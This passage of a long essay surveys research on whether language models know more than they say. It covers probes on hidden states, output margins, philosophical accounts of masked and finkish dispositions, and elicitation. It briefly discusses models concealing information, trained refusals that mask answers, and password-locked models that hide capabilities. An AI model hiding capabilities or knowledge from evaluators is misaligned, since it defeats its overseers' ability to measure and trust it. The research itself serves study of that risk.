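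The result also concerns recognition rather than recall, because the probe reads the hidden states after the model has been given the answer. Gekhman and colleagues compare the model's failure to recall an answer to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. When the probe chose among 1,000 answers sampled from the model, it was right on 23.7% of questions, compared with 22.0% for the most common answer and 21.2% for greedy decoding. When the reference answer was added to sets of samples that lacked it, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%.

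### A model that always answers YES

A model's output probabilities can contain information that is missing from its answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 logic problems. Each problem had a list of premises and a proposed conclusion, and the model had to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change, such as swapping "application" and "module" in a sentence about software tests.

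The model answered YES 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, on types of argument the probe had not trained on. The output margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, had an AUC of 0.887 without any training.

Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. All four margins are above zero, so greedy decoding gives YES each time. But the valid conclusions still have higher margins than the invalid ones, so a threshold of 3.5 would classify all four correctly. In the experiment, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The researchers fitted a single new threshold of about 2.9 and tested it on other types of argument. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked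 equally well and required no labels, only the fact that half the conclusions were valid.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might contain no information about what is right:

1. Miscalibration. The output margin ranks the cases well, but nearly all the margins fall on one side of the threshold. Moving the threshold repairs the answers.
2. Concealment, which they also call misalignment. A probe ranks the cases well, but the output margin does not. Recovering the information requires access to the hidden states.
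3. Absence. Neither the probe nor the margin ranks the cases well, so there is nothing for a linear probe to recover.

The smallest model was mostly a case of miscalibration. Concealment accounted for at most the difference between 0.887 and 0.964, and this difference nearly disappeared in larger models from the same family:

| | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
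| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle-sized model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. A researcher who looked only at the text might have concluded that the largest model was worse at logic.

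To get a case where the knowledge was absent, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given point. Every wrong endpoint was the right one for some other path, so the endpoint alone didn't reveal the answer. The smallest model again always answered YES. On paths of four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was little to recover. On paths of two or three steps, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, a larger gap than in the logic problems, although the probe was much less accurate than it was on those problems.

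One result doesn't fit neatly into any of the three cases. When the possible answers were the letters A and B instead of words with a relevant meaning, the margin of the 4-billion-weight model had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which means it ranked nearly every valid conclusion below the invalid ones. The output still separated valid from invalid conclusions almost completely, but no threshold could correct the answers because the model had connected the letters to the wrong meanings.

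The probe's high score also overstates how well the smallest model followed the arguments. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many of the altered sentences sounded less plausible. The best evidence that the model used the premises comes from altered sentences that used the same words but swapped who did what. On these, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

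### Whether the signal is about the answer

Some probes use a model's hidden states as it processes a question, before it answers, to predict whether its answer will be right. Such a probe might succeed because the hidden states contain information about what that particular model has stored, or because some questions are harder in general. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared these explanations by training probes on one model's hidden states to predict whether a different model would be right. They used three models of similar size, three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems.

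On the full sets, probes on another model's states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. This is partly because the models tend to get the same questions right, with both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math problems. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own states now did better than the best probe on another model's states, closing about 5% of the gap between that probe's AUC and a perfect one. On math problems, they had no advantage.

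The advantage on factual questions was statistically significant but tiny. One of the larger gaps was for Gemma on a set of trivia questions, where the published figures imply an average AUC of about 0.53 for Gemma's own states and 0.50 for the best outside ones. The advantage grew in the deeper layers, which would make sense if it came from the model's attempt to retrieve a particular fact.

A simpler check is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the question's text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) includes this comparison. On the paper's main set of questions, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best text-only classifier. For Llama 3.2 3B, hidden states added 21 to 25 points on two other sets, well above Qwen's margins there. Kazei notes that the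 developers of Llama 3 had trained it to decline questions that it was answering confidently but wrongly, and did not find a similar step in the reports on the other models. If that training explains the difference, the signal may partly be a product of fine-tuning.

Hidden states may also reflect how the model reached an answer more than whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, separated errors that come from strong associations in training from errors with no such basis. A model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia because the two names often occur together. The hidden states for errors of this kind largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while those for the other errors formed distinct clusters that were easy to detect. A probe trained on both kinds of error could therefore appear to detect truth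 when it mainly detects whether the model is recalling something.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, report that earlier findings about truth in hidden states only partly held up in two open models and generalized poorly to text the models had written themselves.

These results weaken the claim that models have special knowledge of their own reliability more than the claim that they have hidden knowledge of facts. If probes on two models can both identify the right answer, both models may know it, as two people can both know the capital of Peru. In the Volvo example, the probe compares answers to a single question, so the question's difficulty can't explain the ranking. Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probe on answers that the models had written. Errors based on strong associations, such as "BMW", remain a problem for their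 study. The probe got the Volvo question right but failed on many others.

### What survives a fair comparison

The final hidden state determines the output probabilities, so any information in those probabilities must also be in the hidden states. With a good enough probe, the internal score should never be lower than an external score from the same prompt. Comparing the two scores is useful for measuring how much more information the hidden states contain, but the result depends on which output score is used.

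In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing among a model's possible answers. For the first, they used fifty labeled questions to find a direction in the hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones, and chose the answer furthest along it. For the second, they used a common output score and chose the answer whose words had the highest probability. In five open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the first method was more accurate by up to 32 percentage points on factual benchmarks.

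That figure probably overstates how much the outputs leave out. The probability of an answer's words is a weak score because different wordings of the same answer split the probability. In *Inside-Out*, the models' judgments of proposed answers always ranked them better than this score did. A fairer comparison would include such judgments and, when the prompt lists the options, the probabilities of their letters.

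The internal direction had its largest advantage, of 38 to 52 points, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hidden knowledge would be most likely to appear here, because training a model to predict what people write may make popular errors probable even if the model has the information to recognize them as errors. But true answers to such questions often deny a popular claim, so a direction fitted to labeled examples might partly track the style of the answers. Villuri and colleagues found a similar problem when models wrote out their own conclusions. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did.

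Moving a threshold could not close the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*. It is equivalent to adding the same number to every answer's score, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged, and *K* depends only on that order. The gap therefore has some other cause.

One possible cause of the gap is training, since the probe learned from 2,000 labeled questions and the output scores used none. Yamin and colleagues note that labels generally bring outside information into a probe, which makes it harder to treat the probe's output as the model's own belief. A researcher could give the output scores the same help by using the labeled questions to choose the best prompt or combine several scores. The model also judged one proposed answer at a time, and showing it several together might narrow the gap. Finally, the definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the experiment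 tried only three.

The evidence for hidden knowledge is therefore strongest for obscure facts that a model has to recall without help. The size of the gap there is uncertain, because a better output score would shrink it and a better probe would widen it. In the logic problems, most of what the probe found was also available from the output probabilities. The rest added 0.076 to the AUC in the smallest model and 0.008 in the largest. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so they are weak evidence of how much hidden knowledge the largest current models have.

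### The four models from the inside

The four invented models can also be compared by the share of pairs they rank correctly. Pairing the right answer with each of the three wrong ones gives three pairs to rank.

| | *K* from output probabilities | *K* from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3/3 | Not measured |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | Not measured |
| Model 3 | 0/3 | Not measured |
| Model 4 | Unclear | 3/3 |

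Model 3 gets zero because the definition counts a tie as a failure. An AUC would normally give half credit for ties, which seems a better description of a model that is guessing.

On this view, we can't tell from the output table alone whether Models 1 to 3 know the answer. Model 2's hidden states might rank R first, and W1 might lead in the output only because the model is biased toward, say, the second option. Even Model 3 could know the answer. Its four equal probabilities show that its final hidden state matches the vectors for the four answer tokens equally well, but another direction in that state might separate R from the rest.

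We have direct evidence of hidden knowledge only for Model 4, and that evidence is weak because it comes from one question. A probe that ranked the four answers at random would put R first a quarter of the time, so we would need to see the same result on many questions. We would also need to test whether Model 4 uses the information the probe finds, for example by reversing the direction that the probe reads and checking whether the model stops answering R when the prompt includes demonstrations.

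How Model 4 fails also matters. A researcher with access to the logits could compare the tiny probabilities it assigns to R, W1, W2 and W3. If R's is the highest, the information has reached the output, and Model 4 is miscalibrated in favor of "I do not know". If the four are in no useful order, and the model also can't pick out R when asked whether each answer is correct, the information is concealed and could be found only by reading the hidden states.

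## Dispositions that are present but prevented from showing

Model 4 always answers "I do not know" to the plain question, although a probe on its hidden states ranks R first. Similarly, a wine glass packed in thick foam will survive a fall, but most people would still call it fragile. Fragility is a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do in certain conditions. If knowing an answer is at least partly a disposition to give it, we need a way to tell whether a disposition is still there when it never shows. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1990s, mostly using glasses, wires and poisons as examples.

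### The simple conditional analysis and its counterexamples

On the obvious definition, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. More generally, a thing is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it would give *r* if it underwent *s*. Philosophers call this the simple conditional analysis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among those who endorsed it. On this analysis, a glass can be fragile for a century without breaking, because its fragility depends only on what would happen if it were struck.

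In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample involving an electrical wire. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire. If the wire is dead, the machine makes it live just in time, so the wire would conduct electricity if touched, although it is dead now. The machine can also run in reverse and make a live wire dead, so that the wire would not conduct electricity if touched, although it is live now. Here, a fink is something that removes a disposition under the conditions that would trigger it.

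A skeptic might ask why the live wire doesn't conduct electricity in the moment before the machine acts. Lewis (1997) replies in *Finkish Dispositions* that many responses take time. Electrocuting someone requires a current of a certain strength for a certain period, and an ordinary circuit breaker can cut the current off before then.

Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998) described a different kind of interference, which leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. Johnston called this a mask, such as the foam around the glass. Bird called it an antidote. *Teleological Dispositions* notes that an antidote may only prevent further damage after a poison has begun to work. Handfield and Bird (2008), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, compare masks and finks using a household fire. A sprinkler that puts out an overheated fire is a fink, because the fire loses its power to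 burn down the house. Steel plates that drop around the fireplace are a mask, because the fire burns as hot as before but can't spread.

There are also mimics, which produce the response without the disposition. An iron pot is not fragile, but it would break when struck if someone had attached a grenade with a sensitive detonator to it.

To rescue the analysis by adding that the glass would break "other things being equal", we would have to specify which other things, which is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics call the definition empty without such a list, since it then amounts to saying that the glass would break unless it didn't.

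### Lewis's repair

Lewis starts from the physical property that does the work. When a fragile glass breaks, the blow and the glass's molecular structure cause the breaking together. He calls such a property a causal basis of the disposition. Leaving out some refinements, his definition has three parts:

1. The thing now has some intrinsic property *B*, meaning one that depends only on the thing itself, so that any exact duplicate would share it.
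2. We suppose that the thing undergoes *s* and keeps *B* until the process has had time to finish.
3. Under that supposition, *s* and *B* would together cause the thing to give response *r*.

This solves the problem of finks. In Lewis's example, a sorcerer will cast a spell to change a fragile glass's structure the moment anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it would break if it were struck and kept its structure, so it is fragile on Lewis's definition.

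Lewis requires the basis to be intrinsic because the sorcerer has done nothing to the glass yet. The glass is an exact duplicate of the unprotected glasses from the same production line. Those glasses are fragile, so this one must be too. Lewis also describes Willie, a weakling who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother, since its basis is in the brother's muscles.

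This repair doesn't work for masks. A glass packed in foam has the same molecular structure before, during and after a blow, so supposing that it keeps the structure changes nothing. The blow and the structure still don't cause the glass to break, so by Lewis's definition the wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck.

Lewis replies that we should describe the stimulus more exactly. A poison is a substance disposed to cause death if someone takes it *without its antidote*, and it keeps that disposition when an antidote is at hand. He suspects that the choice between this description and talk of masking may be only a choice between ways of describing the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if exact duplicates have the same dispositions, and an unwrapped duplicate of the glass is disposed to break when struck, then the wrapped glass is too, and Lewis's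 definition gives the wrong result. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, argues that a reformulated definition can avoid this problem.

In 2008, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed instead that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of all the fully specific situations in which the stimulus occurs. A fragile glass would break in enough of the situations in which something strikes it, even though it would survive in those that involve foam or sorcerers. This account allows dispositions to come in degrees. Its main weakness is that there are infinitely many such situations and no agreed way to measure proportions of them.

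### Masked abilities

In 2008 Michael Fara extended masking from objects to people's abilities. According to Turyn's *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2026), Fara holds that having an ability to do something depends on having a disposition to succeed when one tries. Handcuffs can stop a person from lifting a weight without taking away her ability to lift it. A sorcerer who would weaken her muscles as soon as she tried would be a fink.

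Turyn adds two points that matter for testing. Masks vary in strength, so a glass in thin bubble wrap may crack where one in thick wrap only chips. The right result can also appear while something masks the ability. Suppose a skilled golfer hits a good putt, a gust of wind blows the ball off course, and a jet from a sprinkler knocks it back and into the hole. The golfer has the ability, but the ball went in because of the sprinkler.

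Most of these masks are outside the person. Turyn also counts stress as a mask, giving the example of an overworked man who snaps at a friend although he can normally judge what to say. But stress is a state of the man himself, and some philosophers deny that a person's own state can mask his dispositions.

### Whether a thing can mask its own disposition

Suppose that Lewis's sorcerer enchants his glass in advance, giving it an extra property that would change its structure if anything struck it. Handfield and Bird think that this glass is not fragile. They make the same claim about masks. Joon can't digest lactose, so he adds the enzyme lactase to his milky drinks. He is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme masks it. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant too and that his enzyme masks it. Handfield and Bird conclude that a thing with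 an intrinsic mask for a disposition doesn't have the disposition.

On the other side, Randolph Clarke has described a strong man who acquires an internal condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. His muscles are as good as ever until then, so Clarke calls him strong. Sungho Choi replied in 2012 with an argument that can be set out as follows:

1. If Clarke is right, a thing has a disposition whenever it has a feature that normally gives things that disposition, even if another of its own features would prevent the response.
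2. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals disposed to rust. It doesn't rust, because contact with oxygen gives it a dense protective skin.
3. So if Clarke is right, aluminium is disposed to rust and masks its own disposition.
4. Aluminium is not disposed to rust.
5. No principled difference separates the strong man from aluminium.
6. So we should not say that the strong man keeps his strength, or accept intrinsic finks and masks in general.

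In Choi's similar examples, a flying bird would be disposed to fall because of its weight, and a rectangular brick would be disposed to roll because it is a ball with extra material around it.

Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, accepts that aluminium is not disposed to rust. He rejects the first premise because it omits a second requirement, which supplies the difference that Choi said was missing. He imagines a robot called Batfink, which carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it and has a modulator that disconnects the battery on contact. Anyone who denies that Batfink is disposed to electrocute people has to say that it would gain the disposition if an engineer removed the modulator. But the robot would then differ only in lacking a modulator, or in having an overall structure that is the same as before except for the missing part. Tugby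 argues that an absence can't give a thing the power to kill, so Batfink must have had that power all along.

Tugby derives two conditions from this, which together are enough for a thing to have a disposition with an intrinsic fink or mask. First, the thing must have a part that we would ordinarily take to confer the disposition. Second, it must be possible to remove the interfering feature without making any other positive change to the thing. Aluminium fails the second condition because it naturally forms a protective skin, and the only way to stop that is to turn it into something else, such as an alloy. The brick fails the first because a solid brick has no spherical part in the everyday sense. The bird meets both, and Tugby accepts that a bird that has to work constantly to stay up is disposed to fall.

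Tugby's argument depends on his claim about absences, which Lewis disagreed with. Lewis allowed negative properties into causal bases because they make a causal difference. A follower of Lewis could say that "charged, with no modulator" is the basis of the disposition to electrocute, and that Batfink acquires this disposition only when the modulator is removed.

Fara suggested instead that a thing can have both a disposition and an intrinsic mask for it if the mask is temporary. Someone who gets stomach aches from lemons keeps that disposition while a glass of milk briefly protects him, but would lose it after a permanent operation on his gut. Choi replied with the example of a brick that regularly changes between a block and a ball. Its block shape is temporary, but the brick is not disposed to roll while it has that shape.

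Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, argues that a disposition isn't fully specified until we state the circumstances, and that some dispositions require a response only some of the time. A bird that would fly in 90% of the relevant cases can't also be disposed to fall in more than 10% of them. But a young footballer might count as disposed to score if he scores in 30% of cases, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it in 20%. He can have both, and one can sometimes mask the other. Choi (2017), in *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, replies that this attempt fails and that no principled distinction is in sight.

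In 2010, Lauren Ashwell replied to the conclusion that there are no intrinsic masks. She asked, as Tugby reports, why a thing would need a protective mechanism if it weren't disposed to do harm. She also argued that people who reject intrinsic masks can't consistently hold that dispositions are intrinsic. If a sour fruit contains a protein that makes it taste sweet, then on their view it is not disposed to taste sour. But if a device beside the fruit would block the protein as soon as anyone took a bite, the fruit would taste sour. They would then have no reason to deny the disposition, although nothing about the fruit has changed.

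Choi can accept this, since he has argued that a glass in foam is not disposed to break when struck. It is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that the glass in foam stays fragile because of its internal properties but the enchanted glass does not. The dispute remains open and depends largely on whether absences can be part of a causal basis and whether dispositions must be intrinsic.

### A disposition to give the right answer

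Goldstein and Levinstein consider robust dispositions to act necessary for having a mind, and they leave open whether language models have them. A disposition to answer a question correctly is much less demanding, and a pocket calculator has one. The question is the stimulus and the right answer is the response.

The simple analysis fits poorly when answers depend on chance. Model 1 answers R on 55% of runs, so it might answer R if asked, but it isn't true that it would. Manley and Wasserman's proposal works better because it uses the proportion of cases in which the response occurs. In one respect it suits language models better than glasses. With a fixed prompt and decoding rule, that proportion is just R's probability in the output distribution. But if the prompt can vary, the proportion is again hard to measure, since there is no natural way to weight all the possible wordings of the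 question.

A mask in this setting is anything that stops a right answer that would otherwise appear. A developer can use a system prompt, placed before the user's text, to instruct the model to decline certain questions. A developer can also add an output filter, a separate program that reads the finished answer and blocks it, or fine-tune the model to refuse, which changes the weights.

Whether these masks are intrinsic depends on what has the disposition. Handfield and Bird make this point about a pile of uranium with a fail-safe mechanism that drops moderating rods into it when radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down. The uranium together with the raised rods has this disposition finkishly, because the mechanism, which is outside that system, would drop the rods before a meltdown could happen. The uranium, rods and mechanism together are not disposed to melt down,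 as long as the mechanism works. For a language model, the thing that has the disposition could be the weights, the sampling policy (weights, prompt and decoding rule) or the whole product that a customer uses.

| What blocks the answer | Relative to the weights | Relative to the sampling policy | Relative to the whole product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| System prompt | Outside | Inside | Inside |
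| Trained refusal | Inside | Inside | Inside |

A file of weights is disposed to produce an answer only together with the software that runs it. This resembles the paired dispositions Lewis describes, as when a yellow disc is disposed to cause a sensation in a person who is disposed to have it.

Choi once suggested that, when it is unclear whether a thing has a disposition, we should ask whether an exact duplicate of it could clearly have that disposition. Duplicating a glass exactly is a thought experiment, but a model's weights are easy to copy. If a copy answers correctly without the system prompt or the filter, then the weights in the product are also disposed to answer correctly, and the prompt or filter masks that disposition. Both sides of the dispute about intrinsic masks can accept this if they hold that the weights' dispositions are intrinsic. The method doesn't help with a trained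 refusal, because every copy of the weights also refuses.

For Handfield and Bird, a trained refusal would remove the weights' disposition to answer when asked, because the refusal is both intrinsic and fairly permanent. Fara's distinction implies the same, though an instruction that lasts for one conversation might be a temporary mask on the sampling policy. On Tugby's view, it depends on whether the refusal can be removed cleanly. If a developer trained it with LoRA, deleting the small matrices that LoRA added restores the original model exactly, much as an engineer might remove Batfink's modulator. If the developer adjusted every weight instead, there may be nothing separate to remove, and restoring the old answers would require changes throughout the network.

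This result is awkward for Tugby because a developer can add the LoRA matrices to the original weights and save the sums in one file. Apart from rounding, the merged network computes the same thing as before, but it no longer has a detachable part. It would be strange if saving the network in a different format could destroy a disposition. Tugby might reply that subtracting the matrices again counts as removing the refusal. But then "removing" covers any change that reverses an earlier one, and full fine-tuning can also be reversed if someone kept the original weights.

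The opposite view also has an awkward result, like the one in Ashwell's fruit example. Suppose two websites run identical copies of a model that refuses to answer a question asked on its own but answers it after a few demonstrations. One site automatically adds demonstrations to every question. If an intrinsic mask removes a disposition only when the mask would actually prevent the response, then the model is disposed to answer on that site but not on the other, even though the weights are identical.

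Accepting intrinsic masks also creates what Handfield and Bird call the privileging problem. They discuss people who make mistakes in addition because they forget to carry a digit. If such a person has a masked disposition to give the right sum, he also has a disposition to give the wrong one, and we need to explain why the first shows which rule he is following. A language model also has many competing dispositions. A prompt asking for popular misconceptions may bring out W1 as reliably as demonstrations bring out R. So bringing out R by removing some obstacle isn't enough to show that the model knows it. We need a reason to treat R differently, for example that the same change of prompt produces right answers to many questions that the model would mostly get wrong by guessing.

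For most practical purposes, it is enough to state what the model would do and under what conditions. Both sides can agree that the model would not produce R when asked plainly, and that it would produce R without the trained refusal. Someone assessing what a thief could do with a stolen copy needs the second fact, whichever side is right about the word "disposition". But if knowledge requires a disposition to answer in ordinary conditions, the dispute affects whether training the model to refuse removed the knowledge.

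### A test for masked, finked, weakened and lost

Suppose a model used to answer a set of questions correctly and now rarely does. The following test combines Lewis's causal bases with the idea of removing the interference.

1. Specify the bearer, the questions and the conditions. Record the guess baseline and how often the earlier version was right.
2. Remove or bypass the suspected interference without supplying the answers. Apply the same treatment to a similar model that never learned the facts, to check that the treatment itself isn't giving them away.
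3. Compare the new rate of right answers with the earlier rate and with the guess baseline.
4. Look for the causal basis while the interference is operating, by checking whether the states and weights that used to produce the right answers are still in place when the question arrives.

| | Right answers with the interference | Causal basis when the question arrives | Right answers without the interference |
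|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Few | Still in place | As many as before |
| Finked | Few | Removed by the question | As many as before |
| Weakened | Fewer than before | Partly in place | Still fewer than before |
| Lost | No more than guessing | Gone | No more than guessing |

Finks are rare if the bearer of the disposition is the weights, since the weights normally stay the same while a model runs. A program that overwrote the weights whenever a certain question arrived would be a fink. If the basis of the disposition is a pattern in the hidden states, a fink could be an early layer that erases information later layers need to retrieve the answer.

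It can be hard to tell a weakened disposition from a partly masked one. Suppose a model used to be right 80% of the time and is now right 40% of the time. If it declines half the questions and is right on 80% of those it attempts, a mask is the likely explanation. If it attempts every question and is right on 40%, the disposition has probably weakened, although a mask that turns right answers into wrong ones would produce the same result. Removing one mask may also leave another in place, so a rise from 40% to 60% doesn't show that the other 20 points are permanently lost.

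A recovered answer may also not come from a disposition the model already had. Lewis describes a glass that, when struck, would lose one causal basis for fragility and gain a different one. It would break, but not because of the fragility it had before. Similarly, a model with more time to reason might work out an answer that it used to recall. Treatment that includes more training may create a disposition instead of uncovering one. Tugby mentions the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's example of a knife-shaped piece of butter, which could cut wood if it turned to steel, but that doesn't mean the butter already has a masked ability to cut wood.

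The verdict "lost" is the least secure of the four, because it rests on what the testers tried, and something they didn't try might have worked. In *Modal dispositionalism and necessary perfect masks*, Vetter and Busse consider masks so thorough that the disposition could never show, which they raise as a problem for theories that explain what is possible by what things are disposed to do. A test of answers alone could never distinguish such a mask from a lost disposition. Finding the disposition's causal basis might distinguish them, but the experiments on bracket sequences showed that decoding information from a model doesn't establish that the model would use it.

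Finally, the test can't establish whether a disposition remains when it is intrinsically masked. It can show that the basis survived a trained refusal and that correct answers return once the refusal is removed. Tugby would take this as evidence that the model had the disposition all along, while Handfield and Bird could say that the researchers changed the model by removing the refusal and gave it a disposition it had lacked.

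### Model 4

Model 4 answers "I do not know" to the plain question, but it answers R nine times in ten when the prompt includes demonstrations about other questions. The disposition to answer R can't belong to the sampling policy with the plain prompt, because adding demonstrations creates a different policy. The comparison is evidence about the weights, which are the same in both cases.

As with the probe, a single question is weak evidence, because a model with no information could give R by luck. If Model 4 did equally well on a hundred similar questions, and a model never trained on the facts did not, we could rule out "lost". We can already rule out a fink that changes the weights, because nothing changes them between the question and the answer. To tell whether the disposition has weakened, we would need to compare Model 4 with an earlier version, which the example doesn't include.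 If the earlier version gave R 90% of the time, the demonstrations have fully restored that rate.

That leaves a mask, and its kind depends on why Model 4 declines. If the plain prompt comes with a hidden instruction to decline, the mask is outside the weights, and the weights are disposed to produce R just as a glass in foam is disposed to break. If training produced the habit of declining, the mask is intrinsic. Handfield and Bird would then say that the weights are disposed to produce R when demonstrations come first, but not in response to the plain question. On Tugby's conditions, the weights have both dispositions if some part of the network produces R and the habit of declining can be removed separately. The probe's result makes it more likely that some part of the network produces R. But the probe read the hidden states only after the researcher had supplied each candidate answer,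 so its result doesn't show that the network retrieves R from the question alone.

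## Knowledge as what elicitation can recover

On the fourth view of knowledge, a model knows that *p* if some suitable way of asking would bring out the right answer, even if the usual way doesn't. Model 4 may therefore know the answer, since it declines the plain question but answers R nine times in ten after demonstrations about other questions. We often credit people with knowledge on the same basis, as when a nervous student goes blank in an oral exam but writes down the answer an hour later.

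Nearly everything depends on what counts as suitable. If *E* is the set of ways of asking that count and *t* is a cut-off, a model knows the answer when

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid e) > t \quad \text{for some } e \in E$$

If *E* contains only the plain question, this definition only applies a cut-off to the model's ordinary answers. If *E* contains every possible prompt, any model that can copy text counts as knowing everything, because one such prompt is "The answer is R. What is the answer?"

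Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) face the same problem in defining abilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model has a capability if it performs well with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating single words from French to English can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

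Many prompts fall between these two because they supply a hint. One way to account for the hint is to include it when calculating the guess baseline. Suppose a question has 1,000 equally plausible names as answers, and 50 of them start with B. Telling the model that the answer starts with B raises the guess baseline from 0.1% to 2%. If the model is then right 60% of the time, the hint alone can't explain its success. If the hint had left only two names, the baseline would be 50%, and 60% would be barely better than guessing.

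### Information that is available only for some purposes

People also have information that they can use for one purpose but not another. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) compare an ordinary phone book with one sorted by number. The listings are the same, but you can quickly look up who has a given number only in the second book.

Their human example is Jack, who has a neighbor he rarely sees. When someone asks him the name of the person in apartment 23-H, he can't answer. But when someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she's the person in 23-H. We would expect him to answer both questions if he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, and neither if he doesn't.

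Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to describe Jack's information relative to an elicitation condition, which is a situation in which he has to choose what to say or do. They list the conditions in an access table, along with the information that he can use immediately in each. An access table for Model 4 might look like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| The plain question | None |
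| The question after demonstrations about other questions | The answer is R |
| A question about whether R is correct | Not tested |

Access tables describe what information is available without explaining how it is stored. Elga and Rayo see this as an advantage because it lets us compare minds that work in very different ways. They call this kind of divided state of mind *fragmentation*, though the word can suggest separate compartments that may not exist. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes divided belief states from another explanation of why people can't use all their information. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks fragmentation models are promising but crudely simplified.

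The rows of the table shouldn't be too specific. If every wording of a question had its own row, the table would just list a model's behavior. Elga and Rayo recommend conditions that are narrow enough to capture what the subject would do and broad enough to give a systematic description. "Asked for a name, given an apartment number" is a useful row for Jack, but a row for one odd string of characters that happens to make a model produce R would explain very little.

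Elga and Rayo suggest attributing a belief to someone only when the access table predicts enough of the behavior that people regard as typical of that belief. They reject the simpler rule that someone believes *p* if *p* appears in any row, though David Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for knowledge in 1996. They describe a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless one. The simpler rule would give her two contradictory beliefs about what the man looked like. By Elga and Rayo's standard, one successful prompt is weak evidence that a model believes something, though it is stronger evidence that the model has the information.

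### Facts that models store but cannot recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used this kind of distinction in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to study why models get facts wrong. A model might never have stored the fact, or it might have stored it but be unable to recall it when asked. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.

The test uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each of which links a subject to an object that comes later in the text. For example, the band Oasis (the subject) played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (the object). Each fact has ten questions:

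- Two questions test encoding. They start with the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the object appears, typically about 100 words. One asks the model to continue the passage and the other asks directly for the missing object.
- Four questions test knowledge without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the object (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two reverse questions ask for the subject (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).
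- Four multiple-choice questions test whether the model recognizes the answer.

Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1. If *c* answers were correct and *i* were incorrect, the grade for question *q* was

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c + i}$$

A model passed a question if it scored above 0.5. It encoded a fact if it passed at least one of the two encoding questions, and it knew the fact if it passed all four knowledge questions. The researchers tested encoding without letting the model reason in writing first, so that it couldn't work out the missing words from other facts. They tested knowledge both with and without this reasoning, which they call thinking.

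The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them, according to the paper's introduction (the results section gives 26% to 34%). With thinking, they still couldn't recall 11% to 12%.

Making a model larger helped more with encoding facts than with recalling them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model failed to encode fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. As the models grew, a larger share of their errors involved facts that they had encoded.

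Recall was also worse for obscure facts. The table compares facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages for Gemini-3-Pro.

| | Popular pages | Obscure pages |
|---|---|---|
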